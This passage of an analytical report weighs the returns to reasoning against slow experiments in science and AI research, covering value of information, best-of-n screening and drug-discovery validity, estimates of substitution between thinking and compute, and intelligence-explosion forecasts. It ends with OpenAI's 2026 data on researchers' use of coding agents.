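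The original formula also assumes that the team can try again after a failure. DeBardeleben notes that some observations come only once, and an astronomer who points the telescope the wrong way during a brief event loses the result. If there is only one attempt, with probability *p* of success and a success worth *V*, the best amount to spend on reasoning is α*pV*, regardless of what the trial costs. With α = 0.1, a 20% chance of success and a result worth $50 million, that is $1 million.

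Cheaper tokens raise spending in this case. If tokens become 100 times cheaper, the best budget rises by 67%, because each dollar buys a larger improvement in the chance of winning the same $50 million. The same calculation applies to a shared facility with a fixed number of slots and a long queue of equally valuable projects, where the limit on trials gives researchers a reason to spend more on reasoning about each one as tokens get cheaper.

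### The value of information

Reasoning can also lead a team to cancel a trial. Decision theorists use the term *value of information* for the expected gain from learning something before a decision, and no analysis is worth more than that gain.

Suppose a trial costs $4 million, has a 50% chance of success, and would bring in $10 million if it succeeded. Its expected profit is $1 million. If the company knew the outcome in advance, it would run the trial only when the design was good, earning $6 million half the time, or $3 million on average. Perfect foreknowledge is therefore worth $2 million. A more realistic analysis, which might catch 80% of the bad designs and wrongly reject 10% of the good ones, would be worth $1.3 million. One that caught only 20% of the bad designs and rejected 15% of the good ones would be worth nothing, because the company would make more money by ignoring it.

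The $2 million ceiling is the cost of the trial multiplied by the chance that it would have failed. If the trial cost $40,000 instead, the ceiling would be $20,000. A laboratory with cheap, quick tests therefore has little reason to analyse each one at length.

Trials also provide information, so researchers can use the same reasoning to choose between them. DeBardeleben recommends that every request for time at a scientific facility name the uncertainty the measurement would reduce and explain how each possible result would change the research programme. If the team would do the same thing next whatever the result, the measurement has no value to that decision. But a simulation with a dull result may be very valuable if it rules out a whole branch of later work.

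The calculation is only as reliable as the beliefs that go into it. DeBardeleben points out that every project in a programme can look promising while all of them depend on the same mistaken assumption, and suggests that facilities reserve some capacity for experiments that could expose such a mistake. An AI model that ranks each proposal separately would tend to miss the shared assumption.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

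More reasoning often means more attempts. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that in every period of model releases, AI performance stops improving beyond some number of tokens, though that number has grown over time. One way past such a plateau is to start again. According to the blogger joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a single AI attempt typically levels off, but multiple shorter independent attempts can achieve the same gains as a longer one that kept improving. Someone must then choose which attempt to use. A programmer can run the code from each, but a team facing a slow trial has no such check, which is why it needs the trial.

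DeBardeleben describes a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to narrow them to 40. The programme chooses six to make, and only two fit into the instrument's schedule. The gain from starting with 10,000 compositions instead of 100 depends on how scores vary and how well the simulations predict real behaviour.

If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected score of the best of *n* candidates rises very slowly with *n*. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives exact values of 1.54 standard deviations above average for the best of 10 and 2.51 for the best of 100. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives about 3.9 for the best of 10,000. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds nearly a full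 standard deviation, but the next hundredfold increase adds only 1.35. For large *n*, the best score grows roughly as √(2 ln *n*), which is slower than a logarithm.

A high score in a simulation is useful only if it goes with good performance in reality. *Predictive validity* is how closely a screening test's ranking of candidates matches their ranking by real performance. Researchers often express it as a correlation, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. Multiplying the top-scoring candidate's expected score by this correlation gives its expected real performance. The table shows the results in standard deviations above the average candidate.

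| Predictive validity | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.93 |
| 0.9 | 1.38 | 2.26 | 3.47 |

A laboratory that chooses from 10 candidates with a test of validity 0.9 does better than one that chooses from 10,000 with a test of validity 0.3. With 10,000 candidates, raising validity from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as increasing the number of candidates to 300,000.

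*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) used this kind of calculation to explain why drugs became more expensive to develop even as research tools improved. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold, and the cost of screening a library of compounds later fell about tenfold. Yet the inflation-adjusted research cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

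Scannell and Bosley treated drug development as a search for rare good candidates. In their calculation, each candidate has a true value and a test score that correlates with it to some degree. The company takes forward candidates that score above a threshold, and the calculation gives the proportion of these that are good. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved this proportion more than screening ten times as many candidates did. In some cases it could make up for a hundredfold difference in the number screened. When the correlation was very low, even a huge increase in screening made almost no difference.

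Adding more tests didn't fully compensate for poor ones. In an example where a tenth of the candidates were good, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 required 14 candidates for each good one it found. Two tests at 0.7 required 33, and three at 0.6 required 70. The single test also let through a smaller proportion of bad candidates. A second test could make the selection worse if its results closely matched those of the first but were only weakly related to the candidates' actual quality.

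The mathematics is better supported than the historical claim that predictive validity fell. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that it fell because good disease models lead to good treatments, and companies then move on to diseases they can't model as well. They don't measure the decline. In a later review, they and their colleagues write that drug companies neglect predictive validity partly because it is so hard to measure before projects succeed or fail.

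Screening also gives a rough idea of how α falls as the number of candidates grows. Suppose a candidate must be at least two standard deviations above average to succeed, which about one in 44 are, and the screening test has a validity of 0.5. The best of 10 candidates then succeeds about 9% of the time, the best of 100 about 20%, the best of 10,000 about 47% and the best of a million about 69%. If the cost of reasoning is proportional to the number of candidates, α is about 0.35 between 10 and 100, 0.18 between 100 and 10,000, and 0.08 between 10,000 and a million. A team that already searches widely should therefore spend less per trial as tokens get cheaper, while a team that has barely begun to search has much more to gain from each extra dollar.

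### Why laboratories may buy too little good judgement

In Lubroth's interview, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell argues that AI only produces wrong answers faster when the biological model behind the data is poor. Scannell is more hopeful about companies that first find a test that captures the right biology and then use AI to run it on more candidates. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which more screening helped a great deal when validity was high.

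Companies have little incentive to improve the validity of disease models. Once a company publishes early results from patients, competitors can pursue the same biological target without paying for the better model that identified it. Academics also gain little from the tedious work of checking whether a disease in mice responds to drugs the way the human disease does.

The usual methods of valuing a drug project also ignore the quality of decisions, according to Scannell. They assign each stage of development a probability of success and treat these probabilities as independent. Scannell and John Mellnik instead split the probability of passing a stage into two parts, so that it equals

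(chance the drug is good × chance a good drug passes) + (chance it is bad × chance a bad drug passes)

Suppose 10% of a company's drug candidates are good, and an early test passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Then 26% of all candidates pass, and 31% of those are good. If better reasoning halves the rate at which bad candidates pass, only 17% of all candidates pass, but 47% of those are good. The company avoids many expensive failures, even though its pass rate falls. A company that judges a project's value by the pass rate alone would see this improvement as a loss, and will probably buy less reasoning than it should.

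### Beating logarithmic returns

The slow growth in the best of *n* depends on the value of ideas following a bell curve. Some kinds of ideas vary much more in value, with a few worth far more than the rest. If the chance that an idea is worth more than *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*², the expected value of the best idea grows as the square root of the number considered, so considering 100 times as many ideas makes the best one ten times as valuable on average. But researchers still have to recognise it. A screening test that works well on ordinary ideas may fail on an exceptional one, which is likely to be unlike anything in the data used to develop the test.

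A team can also use reasoning to improve the test itself. If finding and correcting errors in a simulation raises its validity from 0.3 to 0.6, the expected quality of the chosen candidate doubles, however many candidates there are. This can't continue for long, since validity can't exceed 1, but many tests are far below that limit.

Repeatedly improving one design can work better than choosing among many separate ones. If every round of revision adds the same amount, quality grows in proportion to the reasoning. But if the tenth round adds only a tenth as much as the first, and the hundredth a hundredth as much, quality again grows only logarithmically. Engineers are more likely to keep making steady gains when they have a valid test of whether each revision helped.

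A better search method can increase the gain from extra computing power. Forethought gives the example of alpha-beta pruning, which lets a chess program skip lines of play that can't affect its choice of move. In favourable cases, the program can look about twice as far ahead with the same computing power. The computation needed still grows exponentially with the number of moves, but the exponent is halved. Doubling the computer's speed would help much less, because it would leave the exponent unchanged.

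### What thought can replace

The most prominent argument for large returns is in Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei proposes studying the "marginal returns to intelligence" as economists study the returns to land or labour. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory may likewise gain little from more intelligence if it lacks something else. Benjamin Jones quotes this passage at the start of the economic paper on AI in research.

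Amodei lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of some systems, constraints from human society, and physical laws. Particle physicists, for instance, have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and being far more intelligent might not help them much. These limits may be severe in the short run, but Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of them over time, perhaps by developing cell experiments that answer questions that used to require live animals.

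In biology, Amodei expects high returns because much of the progress has come from a few new tools and techniques. The same researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Some discoveries also came long after they became possible. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise it could be used to edit genes.

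This evidence is suggestive but has other possible explanations. Successful researchers attract money, equipment and talented students, so their later discoveries don't come from skill alone. CRISPR's usefulness is also much easier to see now than it was in the 1980s, when it was one of many curiosities that biologists had described. A more intelligent researcher would still have had to decide which of these curiosities deserved laboratory time.

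A better reasoner can also learn more from each trial. Amodei suggests in a footnote that AI could get more out of a first round of experiments so that the second can focus on the key questions. Suppose, for example, a chemist knows that exactly one of 64 plant extracts kills a bacterium, and each test takes a day. Testing the extracts one at a time takes about 32 days on average. The chemist could instead give each extract a different six-digit label made of zeros and ones, then prepare six mixtures. The first contains every extract whose first digit is one, the second every extract whose second digit is one, and so on. Each result gives one digit of the active extract's label, so testing all six mixtures at once identifies the extract in one day.

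However, more thought could not reduce six tests to five, because five yes-or-no results can distinguish only 32 possibilities. The example also depends on convenient facts, such as the extract still working when diluted. François Chollet, an AI researcher quoted in Asia Times, conjectures that intelligence has a similar limit. In Chollet's view, intelligence is a "conversion ratio", and increasing it is like making a ball rounder, which matters less and less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. The chemist has reached such a limit with yes-or-no tests, but a more inventive chemist might find a measurement with eight distinguishable outcomes and need only two tests.

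Amodei accepts that some rounds are unavoidable, and is very sceptical that a century of biological progress could happen in one year, because experiments and new equipment take time and rarely work on the first try. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out a similar objection for AI research, that progress would slow once researchers had fully optimised their experiments unless they also got more computing power.

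Clinical trials are harder to shorten through better reasoning. Amodei attributes much of their slowness to drugs that barely work, because detecting a small benefit takes many patients. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* replies that companies would still have to recruit patients at many hospitals, satisfy unclear regulations and ship temperature-sensitive vials. The article also considers whether trials would become a formality if AI could design drugs that were almost certain to work. That would require far better methods of predicting drugs' effects in people, and companies would need many completed trials to confirm that the predictions were reliable.

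Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* mocks the idea that superintelligent AI would need fewer measurements and could simulate the ones it couldn't make. These are separate claims. Better reasoning let the chemist with 64 extracts make fewer measurements without simulating anything. A simulation can replace a measurement only where there is good reason to trust it. Dsouza's *The Physical World is the Hidden Compute* compares an experiment to a computation that the world performs for the scientist. A chemist who runs a reaction gets the result without calculating the behaviour of every electron. A simulation may be cheaper, but it can't reveal an effect that its designers' assumptions rule out.

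DeBardeleben starts from the opposite side to Amodei, assuming that AI already does nearly all computer-based scientific work better and more cheaply than people. The result would be what DeBardeleben calls the "scarcity inversion", in which ideas and analyses are plentiful but four other things remain scarce: selecting worthwhile questions, physical access to instruments and materials, validating conclusions, and institutions that can take responsibility for decisions.

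Selection and validation are largely reasoning, so capable AI agents should make them cheaper too. DeBardeleben's point about measurements that nobody has made is a convincing answer for physical access, but less so for selection. AI could get much better at choosing a material from 10,000 compositions, and each improvement would save instrument time. DeBardeleben argues separately that only an institution can supply accountability.

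Selection is still far from reliable. DeBardeleben cites a study in which a method based on an AI model's confidence ranked hypotheses better than asking a model to judge them, but still did poorly, even though the hypotheses came from published papers. Better models may improve on this, but how well any method selects depends partly on past measurements. A simulation that has agreed with hundreds of tests on steel may be a poor guide to a new ceramic, and more reasoning will not reveal how large its errors are. Measurements on a few ceramics would, and they would also make the simulation more useful for choosing which ceramics to test next. A slow trial can therefore improve predictive validity and raise the value of the reasoning that a laboratory buys afterwards.

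## Estimates of whether thinking can replace computing power in AI research

Economists have tried harder to measure how far reasoning can replace trials in AI research than in any other field. The trials in AI research are training runs, and the size of any run can be measured in a single unit, the number of calculations it takes. Drug trials have no such common unit, because a cell assay and a study in patients differ in much more than size. The other main input to AI research is researchers' time. Headcounts, wages and chip rental prices are all at least partly public.

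In AI research, reasoning and trials also compete for the same chips, and σ affects how a company divides them. Suppose a company with a fixed stock of chips uses 10% of them for reasoning and 90% for experiments, then finds a way to get ten times as much reasoning out of each chip. The ratio of reasoning chips to experiment chips is multiplied by 10^(σ−1). If σ is 0, the company wants only as much reasoning per experiment as before, and reasoning's share of the chips drops to about 1%. If σ is 2.58, the share rises to about 81%. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) obtained roughly these two values of σ from the same data.

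### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu studied DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. Their main estimates use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and computing power for the research they want to do. By the definition of σ, the mix then responds to relative prices like this:

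ln(*K*/*H*) = constant + σ × ln(*w*/*r*)

where *K* is experiment compute, *H* the number of employees, *w* the wage and *r* the price of a unit of computing. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ as the slope of this line, allowing for lasting differences between companies.

Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies responded by using far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which makes thinking and computing strong substitutes. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data. The larger figure implies a 95% range of about 1.3 to 3.9.

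Researchers may learn little about a very large model from small experiments. In an alternative version of their analysis, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the company's own training runs. They calculated this number by dividing experiment compute by the computing power used to train the company's models. This gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with the guesswork included. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thinking without extra experiments would achieve nothing. With the larger standard error, the estimate is also compatible with values up to about 0.7.

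The same history can support both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper, wages stay the same, and a company uses 100 times as much computing per employee. The ratio of computing to employees has risen a hundredfold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ is 2. But suppose the company's models also take 100 times as much computing to train. A near-frontier experiment then costs ten times as much as before, yet the company still runs as many per employee. The ratio of experiments to employees hasn't responded to the change in price, so σ is 0. The two estimates differ because they count different things as an experiment, and more data of the same kind wouldn't settle which is right.

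Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods. Standard errors, without the allowance for guesswork, are in brackets.

| Data or method | σ between thinking and computing | σ between thinking and near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
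| Local wages used to isolate the effect of price | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Adjusted computing prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

They describe the last row as qualitatively similar to the rest, but its σ of 0.89 is below 1, while the others are above 1. The last row includes an adjustment made after a commenter pointed out that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. If algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, useful computing has become cheaper even faster than rental prices suggest, so the same change in the mix of thinking and computing implies a weaker response to price. A σ of 0.89 implies a limit on how much thinking alone can speed up research, but the limit is high. If thinking and computing each made up half the cost of research, unlimited thinking could speed it up about 300-fold.

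### Weak points in the data

The weakest variable is experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so the regression only measures whether companies employed fewer people when wages rose relative to computing prices, for a given amount of training compute. It contains no information about how many experiments the companies ran. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

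Public records of training compute are also very incomplete. A commenter calculated that the method values OpenAI's experiment compute at about $30 million, whereas the company spent at least $1 billion on research computing in 2024. Whitfill replied that this wouldn't bias σ if the size of the underestimate was unrelated to relative prices. That is correct, but a thirtyfold discrepancy makes it harder to trust that the data measure what they should. The headcounts include product and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

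Companies may not choose the cheapest mix of researchers and chips either. Another commenter guessed that Anthropic would gain more from doubling its researchers than from doubling its chips, even though it spends more on chips. If those guesses are right, its spending on the two was out of proportion to their value by a factor of nine. Hiring takes time and large buyers of chips get discounts, so a company's mix may reflect these factors more than σ.

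The estimates also treat researchers as interchangeable and cover a period when AI did little of the research. Applying them to machine reasoning requires assuming that AI models can substitute for the researchers in the data.

In the online discussion, Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the near-frontier version. They reasoned that if computing power alone were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed σ, but they added that this reasoning was far from certain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, called the findings inconclusive.

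### Borrowing an estimate from factories

Interest in σ comes largely from the idea of a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI systems able to do AI research could improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. They consider the need to run experiments that use a lot of computing power a possible obstacle, but think there are ways around it.

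The research institute Epoch AI is more sceptical. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, it starts by noting that, of the software fields examined, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each currently about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though not that they are irreplaceable. Programmers have also automated much of their work with software libraries and coding tools, without dramatically accelerating research.

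Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used the 0.7 that the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. It thinks a value that low would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. But it calls its evidence low-quality and doesn't rule out a σ of 1 or more in AI research.

Tom Davidson replies in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that the factory figure has implausible consequences. If thinking and computing start out equally important, the figure implies that even an unlimited number of AI researchers, however intelligent, could speed up progress at most sixfold. Davidson thinks any limit below tenfold is implausible. He bases this on asking AI researchers what they could do with abundant help, such as stopping unpromising experiments early or optimising every part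 of the software. This is a judgement, and Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept the low limit.

Davidson's objection about extrapolation is stronger. In studies of σ, the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold, while automated research might multiply the amount of thinking by thousands or millions. The table shows how much faster research would become with a fixed amount of computing, if thinking and computing start out equally important.

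| Increase in thinking | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.91 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 109 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | No limit |

Doubling the amount of thinking gives almost the same result in every column, so experience with small increases is a poor guide to the effect of large ones. Economists usually estimate σ from prices, which distinguish between these values better than output does, but they would still have to assume that σ is the same in every row of the table.

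The elasticity of substitution, σ, may well not stay constant. Davidson notes that long-run estimates of σ tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because businesses find new ways of working when one input becomes plentiful. A factory may need years to reorganise, but AI researchers who think very quickly might do it in days or weeks. Davidson's best guess for σ in AI research is between 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited computing power would hardly slow the early stages of an intelligence explosion but could well stop the later ones.

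### The formula and AI's own history

The CES formula treats its inputs symmetrically, so a shortage of thinking should also limit the gains from more computing power. By one critic's estimate, the computing power available for AI experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold in the 13 years after AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. The research workforce grew perhaps a few thousand-fold. If the two inputs were equally important in 2012 and σ was 0.71, doubling the computing power today would speed up research by only about 1%, yet researchers still ask for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that researchers' pay accounts for only about a third of the cost of training models.

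If researchers and computing power are instead equally important now, the formula implies that computing power was so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have achieved almost nothing, which is also hard to believe.

The objection is weaker if near-frontier experiments are the input that matters. Training runs grew along with the supply of chips, so the number of such experiments can't have increased a hundred-million-fold. Davidson believes that the world can now run fewer of them than ten years ago, and argues that algorithmic progress would have slowed if they were the bottleneck. But individual companies may have kept running as many by spending more. A company whose main training run costs $100 million instead of $1 million can still run 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size of that run, if it spends another $50 million. Without a count of the experiments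 that companies ran, the history is compatible with either view.

### Smaller experiments and research taste

Near-frontier experiments matter less if small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, a company can run 1,000 tests with the computing power of one full-sized run. Whitfill and Wu include this saving in their near-frontier model but show that a constant saving doesn't change σ. To loosen the computing limit further, AI would have to become better than people at extrapolating from small runs.

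Past discoveries suggest that thinking can't easily replace computing power in AI research. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, and colleagues reviewed the literature and ran some small tests. They found that the algorithmic advances that most improved AI at large scale also took the most computing power to find and validate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites a study that retrained historical models with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the largest models. The study accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else a factor of only 2.6.

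Instead of running every test at full size, researchers could try an idea on small models of several sizes and see whether its benefit grows with model size. This would miss any idea that does nothing until a model reaches a certain size, and nobody knows how many such ideas there are.

Researchers can get more out of a fixed number of experiments by choosing them well, a skill AI researchers call *research taste*. Suppose one in 20 of a company's experiments leads to an improvement, and better taste raises that to one in five. The company then makes four times as many discoveries with the same chips. In the CES formula, taste multiplies the contribution of trials, so it raises the limit on output in the same proportion. Adding more researchers of the same ability only brings output closer to the existing limit. A success rate of one in 20 can improve at most 20-fold, although a researcher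 with excellent taste might also pick ideas that bring larger gains.

Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best at their company, instead of as good as the median. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence of the exact size of the effect, but an estimate of σ based on headcount would miss this kind of effect entirely.

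One thought experiment extends the argument beyond human ability. It involves a company with the same chips as OpenAI, but whose staff think ten times as slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If this company would make progress about ten times as slowly as OpenAI, it would be an odd coincidence for the gains from better thinking to stop at the level of today's researchers. Davidson finds this argument strong, but replies that the slow company might have more chips than it could use, whereas today's researchers complain of having too few, so they may already be closer to the limit of those gains.

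Researchers develop research taste partly by seeing how experiments turn out. An AI system could learn from every experiment at a company, while a human researcher might closely follow only a few. But lessons from old models go out of date, and learning about new ones requires new experiments. A shortage of experiments could therefore slow the growth of research taste, the skill that makes up for having fewer experiments.

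### Growth with a fixed stock of chips

The CES formula describes research at one moment, leaving out the effect of today's discoveries on tomorrow's research. To include it, economists use a model of innovation that Charles Jones, co-author of the weak-link model, published in 1995. Whitfill and Wu's version is

rate of improvement = θ × *A*^φ × *F*^λ

where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *F* is research effort, which combines thinking and computing through the CES formula. The constant θ sets the overall pace. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain in quality is harder to find than the last. If λ is below 1, researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work.

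Suppose AI models can do all the thinking and the stock of chips is fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If σ is above 1, research effort eventually grows in proportion to *A*, and progress keeps accelerating if φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiment compute caps research effort, and progress accelerates only if φ is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 implausible, because even a constant human workforce would then produce an explosion.

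A commenter objected that doubling the efficiency of algorithms also lets the same chips run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. The condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1, even if thinking and computing are strong complements. Whitfill and Wu accepted the objection, but it holds only if the same discoveries improve both inputs equally. It also fails if experiments have to keep pace with frontier models, because companies would then use the efficiency gains to train more capable models, and each test would need as large a share of the chips as before.

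A fixed supply of computing power can prevent an explosion even at a σ of 1, where the CES formula sets no limit on output. Economists summarise the returns to research as λ/(1 − φ), which must exceed 1 for an explosion if thinking is the only input. Tadepalli collects published central estimates, which range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. If computing accounts for two thirds of the weight in research and its supply is fixed, these returns fall to a third, or 0.28 to 0.63. Davidson is more optimistic about the returns and thinks they would be comfortably high enough for an explosion at a σ of 1.

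### The length of a training run

A company with plenty of chips must still wait for each training run to finish. The cost of a run depends on the number of calculations, but its length also depends on how many the chips can perform at once. In 2025, training a leading model took about three months, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

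Better algorithms can shorten training. If a company needs half as many calculations to reach a given level of ability, it can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time, but not both. Forethought estimates that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company must also halve its training time, which takes a sixth doubling, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. Slow training matters most in the fastest scenarios, because a company that would otherwise need only one doubling needs two.

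The delay is longer if full automation arrives before companies have shortened their training runs. In a simple simulation that starts with a 100-day run, the explosion takes about 16 months, compared with five months if improvements need no retraining. Starting with a 30-day run roughly doubles the duration instead of tripling it. These simulations end with AI capabilities becoming infinite, so the ratios are more useful than the durations. Forethought also assumes that a company can shorten a run by dividing the work among more chips, and warns that the delay could be much greater if this is not possible. Some improvements, including better prompts, better tools and more efficient inference, need no new run.

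Whitfill and Wu's σ can't reflect this limit, because they measure computing as an annual total. Ninety one-day runs in sequence can use the same amount of computing as one 90-day run, but only the short runs let a researcher learn from one result before choosing the next test. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the length of the development cycle among the measurements that could distinguish self-amplifying progress from merely fast progress.

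### What theory from 2026 leaves out

Tadepalli divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it gets from each chip on those tasks. An explosion needs fast progress in both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a company spreads the same chips over more tasks.

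Each kind of progress needs a return above 1 for an explosion, as with the returns to research above. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% probability, since the data are noisy and come from different periods.

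The chips in this model only run AI researchers. Tadepalli writes that experiment compute "appears nowhere in the model", and neither does a limit on training compute. AI researchers can therefore test as many ideas as they like without using chips or waiting for results. If experiments were another essential input and their number were fixed, they would cap research output, and the acceleration would end however high the other two returns were.

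The model's σ, set at 0.61, measures substitution between research tasks. Learning its exact value would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about an explosion. That result doesn't tell us how much σ between thinking and experiments matters, because the model has no experiments for thinking to replace. The model also treats research taste beyond the human level only as greater efficiency at a task, so it can't represent an explosion driven by much better choices of experiment.

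Cunningham and colleagues do include experiment compute, but without estimating σ. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people only if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The actual gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, though the group thinks it has been rising.

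The 9% figure comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. If engineers write code twice as fast but then wait for test runs, research speeds up less than coding does, so the true figure could be lower. It could also fall as thinking becomes more plentiful relative to experiments. In a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Whitfill and Cunningham write that they don't find overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck, including experiments, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

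Better data could settle some of this. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much computing they use for experiments in each area of research and how that changes over time. They found no public data on the share of companies' research spending that goes on inference. Annual figures for experiments would let economists replace the assumed one-third ratio with a measured one. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to measure σ. These could give similar researchers different computing budgets and test how much those with less computing make up for it by thinking harder. This method wouldn't need to assume that companies choose the cheapest mix.

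## Company records and surveys of where research now waits

Whitfill and Wu had to assume how many experiments AI companies ran, because no company had published a count. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing some records of their research, and technical workers, including researchers, reported in a survey what they gained from AI. These sources describe daily research work more directly than a comparison of wages and chip prices does. But most of them measure activity, which is easier to measure than progress, and the companies choose what to publish.

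### AI agents at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported on the company's own use of coding agents, AI systems that can write code, run it and respond to the results. By mid-August, the median member of its research staff used more than $600 of inference a day, and someone at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than the staff worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The number of experiments per active experimenter was also the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025.

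The dollar figures value tokens at the prices outside customers pay. Fortune (2026) described the $600 as computing costs, but OpenAI presumably pays less than its list price to run a model. The 3.1 workdays amount to 24.8 hours of running time per human workday, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, and several agents can share those hours. Four agents running side by side would accumulate them in a little over six hours. The total also includes time spent on mistaken approaches.

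OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed someone to intervene at least once. Human attention therefore limits how much work agents can do. If each task takes 30 minutes of a researcher's time, one person can handle at most 16 tasks in eight hours, however many agents the company can afford.

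OpenAI published newer figures in November, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median daily use per researcher, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile, at list prices | over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |
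| Success without human help on 2 to 4 hour tasks | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success without human help on 4 to 8 hour tasks | 13% (March) | 35% |

The success rates may have risen partly because researchers got better at choosing which tasks to delegate. They also vary a lot by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks in writing code to run models for users. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

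### What a record number of experiments means

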